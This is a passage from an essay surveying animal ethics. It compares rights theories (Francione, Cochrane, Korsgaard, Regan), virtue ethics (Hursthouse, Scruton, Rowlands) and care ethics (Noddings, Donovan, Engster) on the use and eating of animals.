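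Francione (2004), in *Animals--Property or Persons?*, argues that ownership also explains why welfare laws achieve so little. Nearly everyone opposes unnecessary suffering, and Francione regards almost all animal use as unnecessary, since people can live well without eating animals. But lawmakers take the use for granted and ask only whether a particular treatment is necessary for that use. For example, slaughterhouses must stun large animals, which also prevents injuries to workers and damage to carcasses. Francione concludes that equal consideration cannot apply to animals that people own, just as it could not apply to slaves.

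In The Philosopher, Francione compares a dog to a mobile phone, which its owner may look after or neglect. The comparison overlooks some legal duties that owners have to animals but not to phones. As Cochrane (2009) explains in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, the Animal Welfare Act, which took effect in England and Wales in 2007, requires owners to provide suitable housing and adequate food, protect their animals from pain, and let them behave normally. Francione replies that countries with stricter laws protect animals only slightly better. The English law does let farmers kill healthy animals, but this shows that legislators have not gone very far, not that ownership rules out strong protection.

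If Francione is right, we must stop using animals for food, clothing, entertainment and experiments, and adopt veganism as a moral minimum. Someone starving on a desert island might have an excuse for eating an animal, but not a justification. Francione would also end the breeding of domestic animals, including pets. He lived with seven rescued dogs when he wrote his book, but said that if only two dogs remained in the world, he would not want people to breed them.

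### Cochrane and the interest in liberty

Cochrane also believes that sentient animals have rights, but he derives each right from a particular interest. Cochrane (2007), in *Animal rights and animal experiments*, adopts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a being has a right when some aspect of its well-being is reason enough to place others under a duty. On this view, we cannot assume that animals have a right not to be used just because they have rights. We have to identify the interest that such a right would protect and ask whether it is strong enough to place others under a duty.

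According to Cochrane, animals clearly have a strong interest in not suffering. A person is more psychologically connected to her future self than a dog is to its own, so she may have a stronger interest in avoiding arthritis in old age. But if both have arthritis now, this connection doesn't give her a stronger interest in relief. Cochrane thinks animals' interest in continued life is also strong enough to give them a right not to be killed by researchers. The medical benefits of an experiment don't cancel these rights, because if they did, we should be experimenting on humans, who are better models of human disease.

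Cochrane reaches a different conclusion about liberty. Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, does not know that his friends and wife are actors in a television programme about him. Cochrane also imagines a woman whose upbringing in slavery has left her wanting only to serve her master. Truman has plenty of pleasure and the woman gets what she wants, yet most of us think both would be better off free. Cochrane explains this by their capacity for autonomy, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. He concludes that liberty is good in itself for beings with this capacity.

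Most animals cannot reflect on their desires in this way, so Cochrane thinks liberty is good for them only as a means to other things. A caged hen suffers because she cannot stretch her wings or forage, and that is reason enough to free her. A well-kept animal behind a fence may lose nothing that matters to it. Regan ascribes a simpler "preference autonomy" to animals, the capacity to have desires and act to satisfy them. Cochrane replies that this capacity does not make liberty valuable for its own sake.

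He therefore thinks we may use animals, and even own them, provided we do not make them suffer or kill them. Researchers could carry out painless experiments that the animals survive. The restrictions would still be severe. In a passage from his 2012 book, quoted in Animal People's *BOOKS* column, he calls for an end to bullfighting, whaling, hunting and religious slaughter, and for controlling wild populations with contraception instead of culling.

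*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, a reply to Cochrane, argues that being an agent is enough to give an animal an interest in liberty. It relies on other conceptions of liberty, such as freedom from interference and the republican conception, freedom from domination. On the republican view, a slave is unfree even if her master never interferes with her, because he could do so whenever he liked. A dog with a kind owner is in much the same position. But it is hard to see how the owner's unused power makes the dog's life worse unless it puts the dog at risk. If the risk is what matters, freedom is still only a means to the dog's safety, though perhaps an important one.

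If animals have no right against harmless use, it may seem on Cochrane's view that humans who lack autonomy, such as Fred, have none either. This is less shocking than it sounds, because codes of research ethics already allow some minimal-risk studies of people who cannot consent, as long as a guardian agrees. But nobody may own Fred, and Cochrane would need to explain why, perhaps by pointing to the dangers of letting some people own others.

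### Korsgaard and animals as ends in themselves

Kant held that only rational beings are ends in themselves. In a passage that *Animal Rights* quotes, he described animals as things "with which one can do as one likes". He still opposed cruelty to them because he thought it makes people crueller to one another. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that Kant's account of human value leads to a different conclusion about animals.

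Suppose a woman with a toothache decides to go to the dentist. She treats relief from pain as worth pursuing and expects other people to take it seriously, at least by not stopping her. Her only ground for this is that relief would be good for her, so by acting on it she claims that her good matters. Kant thought we make this claim as rational beings. Korsgaard points out that relief is good for the woman as a creature that can feel pain. If her good matters for that reason, then so does the good of every creature for which things can be good or bad, and all such creatures are ends in themselves.

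A more traditional Kantian might reply that the woman is asking others to respect her rational decision to see the dentist, and that a dog makes no such decisions. But a baby with an ear infection has not decided anything either, and we ought to relieve its pain for its own sake. Korsgaard agrees that only rational beings can make moral laws and hold themselves to them, but she thinks those laws can protect other beings too.

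She also holds that nothing is good or bad unless it is good or bad for someone. She therefore rejects the utilitarian practice of adding up happiness across creatures, since a larger total need not be better for any of them. For the same reason, she thinks it makes no sense to call humans more important than other animals without saying to whom. This makes her less willing than Regan to rank lives, and she would not so readily say that a human in a lifeboat has more to lose than a dog.

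Korsgaard opposes using animals in harmful experiments and killing them for food, even when they have lived well, but she does not oppose all use of animals. In a 2011 essay, she suggested asking what an animal could plausibly agree to if it were able to consent. It would not agree to be killed young for food, but a dog might well agree to live as a companion or guide in return for a good home. *Animal Rights* reports that she ascribes "a right to freedom" to sentient animals. The consent test suggests that this right would allow some kinds of shared life and work.

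### Must those who have rights also have duties?

In 1986, the philosopher Carl Cohen defended medical research on animals by arguing that they cannot have rights because they cannot make moral judgements or govern themselves by moral rules. He concluded that researchers do not violate animals' rights "because they have none to violate" (quoted in *Animal Rights*). Cohen agreed that we should not make animals suffer needlessly, and denied only that they have claims that could block a sufficiently useful experiment.

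Some contractarians reach a similar conclusion because they think of morality as rules that people agree to for mutual benefit, and animals cannot make agreements. On this view, kicking a dog wrongs the owner, who cares about it. Regan objects that if the powerful draw up the rules, they can leave out other humans too. Apartheid would then have been acceptable as long as few white South Africans minded it. He recognises that the philosopher John Rawls avoids this result by imagining people choosing the rules who must ignore their own race, sex and talents. But Regan thinks Rawls still leaves us with no direct duties to young children and others who lack a sense of justice, even though torturing a child wrongs the child whether or not anyone else is upset.

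Regan calls beings who can be wronged but cannot have duties "moral patients". Babies and Fred are both moral patients. If they have rights, then a being can have rights without having duties. Rights-holders also don't need to understand what a right is. A baby can have a right to an inheritance without knowing it, and a guardian can claim the money on the baby's behalf.

Cohen argued that human babies and people with severe disabilities have rights because they belong to a kind of being that is characteristically capable of morality. But it is hard to explain why an individual's rights should depend on what others of its kind can do. If they did, a chimpanzee that learned to reason about right and wrong as well as any adult human would still have no rights, which is hard to believe. Cohen could avoid this conclusion by saying that either personal ability or membership of the right kind is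 enough, but he would still have to explain why membership matters for those who lack the ability.

Even some defenders of animals dislike comparing animals with disabled people. *Animal Rights* notes the objections that such comparisons reduce disabled people to their deficits and could lead others to treat disabled people worse instead of treating animals better. These are good reasons to choose examples carefully, and the argument works just as well with babies as the example.

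Cohen's objection is stronger if a right is a power to control someone else's duty. This is the "will" theory of rights, and it excludes pigs because they can't enforce or waive a duty. Under the "interest" theory, a right protects something important to its holder, so pigs easily qualify. The will theory also has difficulty explaining how babies can have rights, unless guardians can make choices for them, in which case guardians could presumably act for pigs as well.

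### Where the rights theorists part

Suppose a researcher offers a rat two kinds of food, records which it prefers, and then gives it a comfortable home for the rest of its life. The rat never suffers, and nobody kills it. The four theories treat the experiment differently:

| Theory | What gives the rat rights | The experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Regan | Being a subject-of-a-life | Wrong, because the researcher uses the rat as a resource |
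| Francione | Sentience | Wrong, because the rat is property |
| Cochrane | Interests strong enough to create duties | Permissible, because it harms no such interest |
| Korsgaard | Having a good of its own | Probably permissible, if the rat could plausibly agree to it |

All four would object if the researcher planned to kill the rat painlessly afterwards, because they think animals like this have a strong claim to go on living. They disagree mainly about use. Regan and Francione think the rat has a claim not to be used merely as someone's resource, whether or not this harms it. Cochrane asks whether the experiment damages any of the rat's interests and concludes that it does not.

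Regan and Francione could point out that we can wrong people without affecting what they experience, as when someone assaults an unconscious woman who never finds out. But the woman would object to the assault if she knew of it, and it violates her authority over her own body. It is harder to say what the rat loses by taking part in the experiment. If rights must protect something that makes a difference to their holder, Cochrane has the stronger argument. Regan rejects that condition because he grounds the right to respect in the rat's inherent value, so the disagreement about harmless use is partly about whether every right must protect an interest.

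### Rights and utilitarianism as guides to action

Singer had argued that utilitarianism gives clearer practical guidance than theories of rights, which need complicated exceptions and rankings to deal with conflicts. Francione argued in 1997 that rights theory gives clearer guidance on animals. He compared the theories at three levels: what the ideal world would be, how individuals should act, and how campaigners should try to change society.

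A rights theorist's ideal is that people stop using animals as resources. Singer's ideal is equal consideration for equal interests, but it is hard to say what that world would look like without knowing the consequences of every practice. The same difficulty affects personal choices. On Regan's view, we should not eat animals or wear their skins, whereas a utilitarian has to predict the effects of each choice and compare suffering across species. Singer said that some blow must hurt a horse as much as a slap hurts a baby, but that he did not know what it would be. Frey and Singer, both utilitarians, disagreed about whether abolishing factory farming would do more good than harm.

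Francione is right that a ban is easier to follow than a calculation, but that does not make the ban correct. His comparison is also a little unfair, because it sets a firm rule against case-by-case utilitarianism. A two-level utilitarian who refuses to eat animals, as John and Sebo recommend, has equally clear guidance about what to eat. Rights theorists also face hard cases. Francione admits that they need further principles when, for example, building houses that people need would drive out the animals living on the land.

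The difference is sharper in politics. Singer urged campaigners to support any law that reduces animal suffering. Francione imagines researchers who burn animals for five minutes without anaesthetic and, after protests, offer to stop one second sooner. This would reduce suffering, but no campaigner would be satisfied. He thinks Singer's advice gives campaigners no way to tell a worthwhile reform from a trivial one. But a utilitarian can reply that campaigners should press for the largest reduction they can get, and accept one second only if nothing better is possible.

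Francione wants campaigners to seek outright prohibitions that protect some interest of animals, however much people would gain from violating it. A ban on using animals in drug-addiction experiments would qualify, but a law requiring larger cages would not. He also holds that campaigners should not propose a gentler form of exploitation as a substitute for the one they oppose. For the same reason, he criticises animal advocates who joined the American Meat Institute in promoting guidelines for more humane slaughter.

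Francione argues that welfare reforms take the ownership of animals for granted, and that a rights advocate must not sacrifice the basic interests of animals alive today to help others in the future. But supporting a law that requires larger cages need not sacrifice any animal. If the hens will be caged whether or not the law passes, it gives them more room. People who believe a prisoner is innocent can campaign for better prison food without conceding that he belongs there. Francione also fears that such reforms make people more comfortable with using animals. If he is right, a utilitarian would have reason to oppose them too, and if he is wrong, someone who believes in animal rights could support them while still demanding abolition.

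## Virtue ethics and the treatment of animals

Utilitarians and rights theorists usually decide which animals count and then apply a principle to them. Virtue ethicists start from words such as "cruel", "greedy" and "kind", which most of us already use about the way people treat animals. In *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals*, Rosalind Hursthouse (2011), one of the founders of contemporary virtue ethics, argues that Singer and Regan each picked out a single virtue, compassion for Singer and respect for Regan. She adds that people can also treat animals selfishly, irresponsibly or arrogantly.

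### From character to action

A virtue is an excellent trait of character, and having one takes more than good behaviour. Mark Rowlands (2012), in *Virtue Ethics and Animals*, describes a woman who never acts dishonestly, but only because she fears getting caught. She lacks the virtue of honesty, because an honest person also deplores dishonesty in herself and others. Virtues require judgement too. Hursthouse thinks a man who cannot bring himself to kill a bird that his cat has mauled has too little compassion, not too much, since a better person would quickly wring the bird's neck.

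In virtue ethics, the right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Hursthouse derives "v-rules" from this, such as "do what is compassionate" and "do not do what is cruel". To apply them, we describe the act truthfully, ask which virtues or vices it expresses, and ask what a compassionate, just and temperate person would do in our place.

A shopper who buys cheap bacon can truthfully call this "buying breakfast", but that description leaves out how the pig lived. If she avoids thinking about that, she is already being a little dishonest. Once she acknowledges how the pig lived, she can ask whether buying the bacon is callous or self-indulgent. Compassion matters more here than justice, because Hursthouse allows that justice, if tied strictly to rights, applies only between human persons.

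### Setting moral status aside

In *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals*, Hursthouse (2006) argues that we can decide how to treat animals without first settling their moral status. Any line between beings that have moral status and things that lack it puts very different things on the same side. She gives the example of human embryos. If they lack moral status, we may kill them, but it is still not obvious that we may experiment on them. If fish, mice and humans all have moral status, we still need to know what to do when their interests conflict. Singer and Regan deal with this by giving some animals stronger claims than others, which she calls "animal elitism".

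Assigning moral status also means ranking beings in advance. Imagine that Hursthouse has escaped from a burning building and her cat is still inside. On the usual rankings she outranks the cat, so she should not risk her life for it. But she has taken responsibility for this cat, and if the risk is fairly low and her death would devastate nobody, going back might be a good decision.

For similar reasons, she rejects the idea that favouring our own species is always wrong, comparing it to favouring our own family. A parent may give a birthday party for their own child and not the neighbour's, but it would be callous to ignore a neighbour's child who was alone and in distress. Likewise, leaving a dog in a burning building to rescue a baby is very different from leaving it there to avoid missing a party.

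Hursthouse has also found that arguments about status put people off. Some of her students start to feel uncomfortable about how we treat animals, then seize on the claim that animals are our equals as an excuse to dismiss everything else.

### The case against factory-farmed meat

Vegetarianism is not itself a virtue, because it is a practice rather than a character trait, and people take it up for reasons as different as health and fashion. But Hursthouse thinks virtuous people who can choose what they eat will tend to adopt it. Her argument against buying factory-farmed meat goes roughly like this:

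1. Factory farming causes animals a huge amount of suffering. It would be dishonest to deny this and callous to shrug it off.
2. It is cruel to inflict suffering for a purpose that does not justify it.
3. Most people in rich countries do not need meat. They eat it because they enjoy it, and their enjoyment does not justify what factory farmers do to animals.
4. So factory farming is cruel.
5. Compassionate people are not willingly party to cruelty, and buying the meat makes us party to it.
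6. Temperate people do not pursue the pleasures of food at the expense of other virtues.
7. We should do what a virtuous person would characteristically do in our circumstances.
8. So those of us who do not need factory-farmed meat should not buy it.

Premise 5 connects the shopper to the farmer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, most contemporary arguments for vegetarianism need a connection of this kind, because they start from the claim that producing meat is wrong and have to show that eating it is wrong too. Hursthouse defends hers by pointing out that a man who scrupulously avoids owning slaves but enjoys the fruits of slave labour is not just.

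Halwani (2020) complains in *Temperance and Eating Meat* that virtue ethicists have said little about temperance, although it is crucial to eating. Hursthouse does discuss it, observing that temperate people gradually stop wanting what they have reason to refuse, as many new vegetarians find. Temperance can also apply where compassion may not. Trawling is destructive and wasteful, so she thinks buying affordable fresh fish may be self-indulgent whether or not fish feel pain.

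The conclusion has exceptions. Someone stranded without food in the Australian outback may kill and eat a rabbit, and people who struggle to feed their children cannot be choosy. A dinner guest may eat meat out of politeness, though Hursthouse admits that if she has not told her friends she is a vegetarian, her real reason for eating it may be cowardice.

### Asking more of shoppers than consequentialists do

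In *Vegetarianism and Virtue*, Nobis (2002) assumes for the sake of argument that one person's shopping has no effect on how many animals farmers raise. A consequentialist then seems to have no reason to abstain from meat for the animals' sake. Nobis thinks consequentialism may demand too little in this case, although critics often say it demands too much.

Nobis borrows an example from the philosopher Jordan Curnutt. A man buys a lamp made from the remains of Jews whom the Nazis murdered, and points out that refusing it would not bring anyone back or prevent any future murder. The man is right about the consequences, but most of us think a decent person would not want the lamp. Nobis concludes that we should not benefit from very bad practices, or support them even symbolically, when we can easily avoid it. Virtue ethicists can readily accept this principle, since refusing to benefit from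 cruelty is part of being compassionate.

The lamp is an imperfect comparison because part of what horrifies us is the treatment of human bodies, and someone who feels no such horror at leather shoes will not think the cases are alike. The principle is more convincing for clothes made by slaves, where we object to how the clothes were made rather than what they were made of.

Nobis is not a virtue ethicist. He thinks the theory cannot explain why compassion is good, whereas consequentialists can say that compassionate people tend to make the world happier. He therefore compares whole lives rather than single purchases, and argues that a consistently compassionate person, who would be vegetarian or vegan, would live the life that produces the most good. He admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The experiments John and Sebo describe, in which people who had just eaten beef showed less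 concern for cows, give him a little support. But a generous doctor who eats chicken might do more good than most vegans, and it is not obvious that giving up chicken would make her a better doctor.

### Mercy towards the powerless

Rowlands bases his case on mercy, the virtue we show towards those who can neither help nor hurt us. He takes the idea from the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that humanity's true moral test is how it treats the animals at its mercy. Rowlands argues that a man who is kind only to people who could help or harm him is not really kind, because only self-interest could explain why he treats others differently. Similarly, a friend who deserts us when we lose our influence was never loyal. Someone without mercy therefore lacks many of the other moral virtues. Since almost all animals are powerless against us, Rowlands concludes that a virtuous person will treat them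 with mercy.

This is a good argument against people who are kind only to the powerful, but most meat-eaters are not like that. They look after babies and give money to strangers who will never repay them, so self-interest does not explain why they treat pigs differently. They may believe that pigs matter less, and Rowlands needs a further argument to show that they are wrong. A humane farmer could also claim to treat pigs mercifully.

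### Scruton's defence of eating meat

The English philosopher Roger Scruton thought that a virtuous person could eat meat, and even ought to. He argued that rights make sense only for members of a moral community, who run their own lives, settle disputes by negotiation and can have duties. He excluded animals from this community but did not conclude that we may treat them as we like. According to an article in Times Higher Education, besides rights and duties, he thought morality was rooted in sympathy, the contrast between virtue and vice, and piety, by which he meant recognising our frailty and receiving the world as a gift. Wiggins (1996), in *From piety to a cosmic order*, describes this view as a combination of Kant, Hume and ordinary morality, so Scruton was a virtue ethicist only in part.

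He held that our first duty to animals we rear for food is to give them a fulfilling life. He said that sympathy and piety "both speak against the battery farm and the veal crate", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *The morality of creature comfort*. First Things' *The Grammar of Animals* adds that looking after animals on a good small farm makes the farmer wiser and more merciful, though it concedes that such farms are not the norm.

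Scruton's *A Carnivore's Credo* (2006) drew on a paper he had given in a debate with Singer at Princeton. Russell Moore's *Compassionate carnivory* (2006) reports that Scruton regarded pets, but not animals raised for food, as honorary members of our moral community. Scruton also claimed that people who care about animals have a duty to eat meat. In a passage reproduced in *Just call me a conscientious carnivore* (2011), he predicted that if only people indifferent to animal suffering ate meat, compassionate farming would end and all farm animals would live in battery conditions, because vegetarians would put no economic pressure on farmers to change.

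Scruton could therefore accept Hursthouse's whole argument against factory-farmed meat. He disputes premise 3 only when we extend it to humane farms and claim that our enjoyment of meat does not justify what even the best farmers do to animals. He thinks a decent person may rear an animal well and then eat it, and Hursthouse's argument about suffering does not show otherwise. To object to humane farms, she needs her further claim that a thing's being alive is always a reason not to kill it, which only another reason can override. She and Scruton would then have to settle whether a good meal is reason enough to kill an animal.

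Scruton's claim that there is a duty to eat meat is harder to defend. If compassionate people gave up meat, farmers would presumably raise fewer animals, and vegetarians could still campaign for laws against cages. His argument gives people who already eat meat a good reason to pay more for it, but it does not show that vegetarians ought to start eating it.

### Is cruelty wrong because of what it does to us?

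Critics may suspect virtue ethicists of sharing Kant's view that the main thing wrong with torturing a dog is the damage to the torturer's character. *On a Failed Defense of Factory Farming* quotes the philosopher Tim Hsiao, who accepts a version of this view. Hsiao thinks animals lack moral status, so what counts as cruelty to them varies from person to person. In his view, a man might work in a slaughterhouse all his life without anything being wrong with his character.

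Cruelty does not vary in this way on Hursthouse's definition. Some experimenters inflicted horrifying suffering on cats to find out how much pain they could stand before it killed them. She calls this cruel, whatever the experimenters felt, because the knowledge was far too insignificant to justify the pain. Virtuous people also do not act for the sake of their own virtue. We think less of someone who visits a friend in hospital because it is the right thing to do than of someone who goes because the friend might like company. Likewise, a compassionate person frees a dog from a trap because the dog is in pain.

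That is a good answer about motives, but it doesn't answer Nobis's question of why compassion is a virtue. If virtue ethicists say that compassion helps humans to flourish, their explanation still depends on the benefit to humans. A better answer is that compassion is a virtue because suffering is bad for whoever suffers, and a good person responds to that. This meets the objection, but it makes the animal's suffering more fundamental than anyone's character, which brings virtue ethicists closer to Singer.

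### Does the theory tell us what to do?

*Eating Animals*, a textbook chapter, suggests that the lack of clear guidance may be the most troubling problem for virtue ethicists. It asks whether Angela, a vegetarian, should eat the duck that a friend has chosen and paid for at an expensive restaurant. Integrity is a reason for her to refuse it, but gratitude is a reason to eat it. Hursthouse accepts that some questions have no general answer. She says that what to do about urban rats depends on the situation, because a family in an infested block of flats is in a different position from someone who can easily catch the rats and release them.

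Utilitarians would also want to know the circumstances, so this is not a weakness specific to virtue ethics. A greater worry is that virtue ethicists can agree about the circumstances and still reach opposite conclusions, as Hursthouse and Scruton did about fox-hunting. Rowlands examines their dispute in an earlier chapter, also called *Virtue Ethics and Animals*. Scruton argued that hunters are not cruel, because they regard the fox's pain as an unwanted by-product, and that they show courage. Hursthouse replied that hunters are at least callous, since the pain matters less to them than it should, and that courage means facing danger for a worthwhile end.

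Rowlands agrees that fox-hunting is callous but thinks facing one's fear may be a worthwhile end. We could rank kindness above courage, but he notes that a theory that ranks virtues starts to resemble Regan's, with virtues in place of rights. He prefers to ask whether hunters could show the same courage without the callousness. They could do so by drag-hunting, in which hounds follow an artificial scent and nobody kills a fox.

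This test works when there is a harmless substitute, but it does not settle the dispute about humane farms. A farmer who kept sheep without killing them would produce no lamb, and the two sides disagree about how much that matters. Hursthouse tells readers to consult their own understanding of the virtue and vice terms, but Scruton did so and disagreed with her. Her definition of cruelty also requires us to judge whether a human benefit justifies an animal's suffering. That judgment depends on how much the suffering matters, so she cannot entirely avoid the question that theories of moral status try to answer.

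### Must a virtue ethicist be a sentiocentrist?

A virtue ethicist need not be a sentiocentrist. Animal Ethics' *Virtue ethics and care ethics* maintains that any plausible virtue ethic will treat cruelty and indifference to suffering as vices, which suggests that all sentient beings count morally but leaves open how much. *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals (2005)* observes that virtue ethicists tend to regard human capacities as superior to those of animals in morally significant ways. Hursthouse refuses to rank beings in this way, but Scruton could condemn battery farms while keeping animals outside the moral community.

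Hursthouse rejects outright the idea that only sentient beings count. She thinks "respectful love", which means wishing living things their own good without presuming to run their lives, can extend to plants as well as animals. She finds this hard to accept, but sees much truth in it. Such love would rule out mindlessly slashing at plants on a country walk. She also imagines engineers creating farm animals that cannot feel anything, so that we could eat meat without guilt. A sentiocentrist could not object on these animals' behalf, but Hursthouse thinks creating them for this purpose would be arrogant and self-indulgent.

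Another virtue ethicist could reply that love is appropriate only toward beings that can have good or bad experiences. This view of love would make her a sentiocentrist, but virtue ethics does not require it.

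## Care ethics and relationships with animals

Hursthouse thought it might be right to go back into a burning building for her cat, because she had taken responsibility for it. Care ethicists center their moral theory on such responsibilities, and they think we learn what we owe to particular individuals by paying attention to them.

### Attention, response and dependence

Care ethics began in psychology. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Carol Gilligan criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral development for prioritising reasoning about rights and rules. In one well-known test case, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he cannot otherwise get to save his wife. The girls Gilligan interviewed were less inclined to treat such dilemmas as "a math problem with humans" and more inclined to ask about relationships and responsibilities. In *Toward an Ecological Ethic of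 Care* (1991), Deane Curtin mentions research suggesting that most people can reason either way, though women more often prioritise care and men rights.

The philosopher Nel Noddings developed an ethical theory of care in *Caring* (1984) and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, also applied it to moral education. On her account, the carer takes in what someone else is going through and sets aside her own projects to help. The one cared for then responds in a way that completes the relationship. Suppose a dog that usually runs to the door stays in her basket. Her owner feels her paws, notices where she flinches, and gives up his evening to take her to a vet. When she runs about again, he can see that his care has reached her. He has a special responsibility to help her because she depends on him and cannot get to a vet on her own.

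Singer and Regan argue very differently, but neither bases his case on affection for animals. Singer began *Animal Liberation* with a story about a woman at a tea party who told him that she loved animals and then took a ham sandwich. He added that he and his wife did not "love" animals. Regan insisted that reason, not sentiment, compels us to respect animals. In *Animal Rights and Feminist Theory*, Josephine Donovan (1990) objects that both men share a bias towards rationalism, which in Descartes's philosophy helped to justify the abuse of animals. Curtin complains that rights theorists value animals only for resembling us, and picture morality as a contest between separate individuals with competing claims.

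Some of this is unfair, since a utilitarian also has to find out what a particular pig enjoys before weighing her interests. Few care ethicists rely on feelings alone, though Palmer and Sandøe point out that people who do have trouble explaining their views to others. Care ethicists disagree with impartial theorists mainly about what counts as a reason. A care ethicist thinks my relationship with my dog is itself a reason to help her before a stranger's dog. A utilitarian doesn't count it as a basic reason, but may accept that it is efficient for owners to look after their own pets.

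Care ethicists need not be sentiocentrists. Todd May quotes a definition of care by Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher that covers everything we do to maintain our "world". He takes that world to include the environment and precious objects. Curtin thinks a climber can care for a rock. A sentiocentrist can adopt the same habits of attention but would say we cannot wrong the rock by neglecting it.

### Noddings and the limits of obligation

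Noddings herself thinks our obligations to animals are limited. When we see a creature writhing in pain, we feel that we must do something, and she thinks this gives us an obligation not to hurt any animal without justification. She thinks we owe more than this only to animals that can respond to our care and with which we have some connection. Her cat waits on the kitchen counter each morning for milk and affection, and she thinks she owes it both. She would not drive away a needy stray either, because living with one cat has prepared her to care for others. She has no relationship with rats, so although she would not torture one, she would shoot it cleanly if she got the chance.

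Noddings allows people to raise and eat animals as long as they spare them pain and terror, though she admits to some sadness at feeding a duck one day and serving it to her family soon afterwards. She also argues that vegetarians would defeat their own purpose if everyone joined them, because large farm animals would then survive only in zoos and preserves. But a vegetarian may want people to stop killing pigs rather than to keep as many pigs as possible, and breeding fewer pigs doesn't kill any. Noddings herself denies that we have obligations to animals as a class.

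In a footnote to her 1990 article in the feminist journal *Signs*, Donovan observed that Noddings showed affection for her pets while endorsing meat-eating, and she blamed this on "unexamined speciesism". Noddings responded in *Signs* in 1991, and Donovan wrote a reply. Noddings had already argued in her book that treating species differently is not speciesist when they respond to us differently. In her view, a child can grow intellectually and learn to care for others, whereas a cat's responses stay much the same.

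This may explain why Noddings puts children before cats, but not why she puts cats before pigs. A pig can also come when called and enjoy having its back scratched. The main difference is that Noddings has let cats into her home, which seems an arbitrary reason for eating one animal and not the other.

Curtin thinks caring should not require reciprocity. Teachers need to see that their pupils have understood, but we can work to help women in a distant Indian village without expecting anything in return. By reciprocity, Noddings does not mean repayment, which weakens his criticism. A baby meets her condition just by settling when someone feeds it. But Curtin is right that we can help people who will never know who helped them, and this seems to count as care.

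### Donovan and Adams on listening to animals

Donovan thinks we should not kill or eat animals because "they do not want to be so treated, and we know that". She compares animals to the girls in Gilligan's research, whose point of view psychologists had overlooked, and to the workers in Marxist theory, who understand their oppression because they know they are not things. Animals cannot put their objections into words, but they express them by struggling, biting, screaming and running away. Donovan calls her approach dialogical because it involves listening to animals and caring about what they tell us.

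Carol Adams edited *The Feminist Care Tradition in Animal Ethics* with Donovan, and Lucas (2005) credits her with the first article on the connection between feminism and vegetarianism, published in 1975. Adams says people find it so easy not to listen because the animal is an "absent referent" in talk about meat. When a host offers a guest ham, for example, neither has to think about the pig.

Cattle do not always protest, however. The animal scientist Temple Grandin has tried to make slaughterhouses less frightening for them, and the French philosopher Anne Le Goff describes this as a work of care. In an essay in the *Journal for Critical Animal Studies* (Volume 11, Issue 1, 2013), Donovan replies that Grandin has missed the cattle's most important message, that they do not want to die. They may walk calmly down the ramp, but they would not if they knew it led to slaughter. Donovan makes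 a possible exception for the Gandhi dairies in India, where cows keep their calves and nobody slaughters them.

Donovan's reply shows that listening is not enough. A cow walking calmly down a ramp expresses no objection to slaughter. Donovan has to infer what the cow would want if she understood, and this requires a view about what is good for cows. We need such a view even when an animal does object. A cat may fight the vet's needle as hard as it would fight an attacker, and a caring owner will hold it still because the injection will help. Donovan can say, very plausibly, that death, unlike the injection, is bad for a healthy cow, but Regan and Francione say the same without appealing to care.

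### Curtin's vegetarianism and Gruen's empathy

Curtin calls himself a "contextual moral vegetarian". He rejects an absolute rule against eating meat, and he would kill an animal if his son were starving. He also does not criticise the Ihalmiut, who live where it is too cold to grow crops and who thank the deer they eat. But he finds the case for vegetarianism completely compelling for well-off people in rich countries. They have other food, most of their meat comes from factory farms, and some of it comes from land that once fed local people in poorer countries. He thinks women in particular have reason to consider going vegan, since eggs and milk come from the reproductive systems of female animals.

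A utilitarian could accept most of these exceptions, and Hursthouse makes similar ones for people who have little choice about what they eat. Unlike them, Curtin gives weight to his own relationships. He would save his son partly because it is his son.

Lori Gruen starts from relationships with animals that people tend not to notice. In Wesleyan University's *Gruen Discusses Her New Book Entangled Empathy* (2015), she says that we are already in relationships with all sorts of animals, and that most of them are not very good. In this sense, someone who buys bacon has a relationship with a pig they never met. Gruen says we should acknowledge these relationships and then try to improve them, which nearly always means promoting the animals' well-being. Her publisher, Lantern, describes entangled empathy as a blend of emotion and cognition in which we attend to another's experience of well-being.

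*Understanding Others in an Alienating World*, a sympathetic commentary, questions Gruen's picture of traditional moral theory as a set of abstractions that leave out what gives our lives meaning. Myisha Cherry, in *What an [En]tangled Web We Weave*, challenges Gruen's account of how empathy moves us to attend to others. An example that Donovan discusses supports Cherry's doubt. When the French writer Pascale Molinier visited a factory pig farm, she noticed the pigs' suffering and was moved enough to feel physically sick, but she went on eating meat and admitted that she lived with the contradiction.

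### Engster on the dependence we create

Daniel Engster's *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare* (2006) gives a more systematic account of where our duties come from. Each of us needed other people's care to survive infancy, and most of us will need it again when we are ill or old. By seeking it, we imply that people who can help humans in need ought to do so. We would therefore be inconsistent if we refused to help others who make the same claim on us. Engster concludes that we have a duty to care for other humans, whatever their mental abilities, but no such duty to animals in general, because most of them can survive without us.

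Engster thinks that sympathy, rather than strict duty, requires us to rescue a cat drowning in a pond, and that we acquire a duty when we make an animal dependent on us. A person who keeps a cat in a city apartment must meet all its needs, whereas a farmer may owe a barn cat only water on hot days and a warm place to sleep in winter. Clare Palmer uses a similar distinction to argue that we usually owe assistance to domesticated animals but not to wild ones.

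Engster calls his view "blatantly speciesist" but thinks he can defend it. He argues that we must save a human baby from a burning house before our own dog, because the baby has a claim on us that we have all made on others. But it is not obvious why this claim should cover only humans. A drowning man wants help because he will die without it, and so does a cat in the same position. Engster agrees that consistency requires us to sympathise with the cat's needs, but he does not fully explain why it creates a duty to the man and only sympathy for the cat.

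Engster thinks factory farming must end because farmers have made billions of animals dependent on them and then deprived the animals of exercise, clean surroundings and relief from pain. He holds farm owners, managers and workers primarily responsible, but also blames shoppers. He has no objection to eggs or wool from animals that farmers treat well and do not harm.

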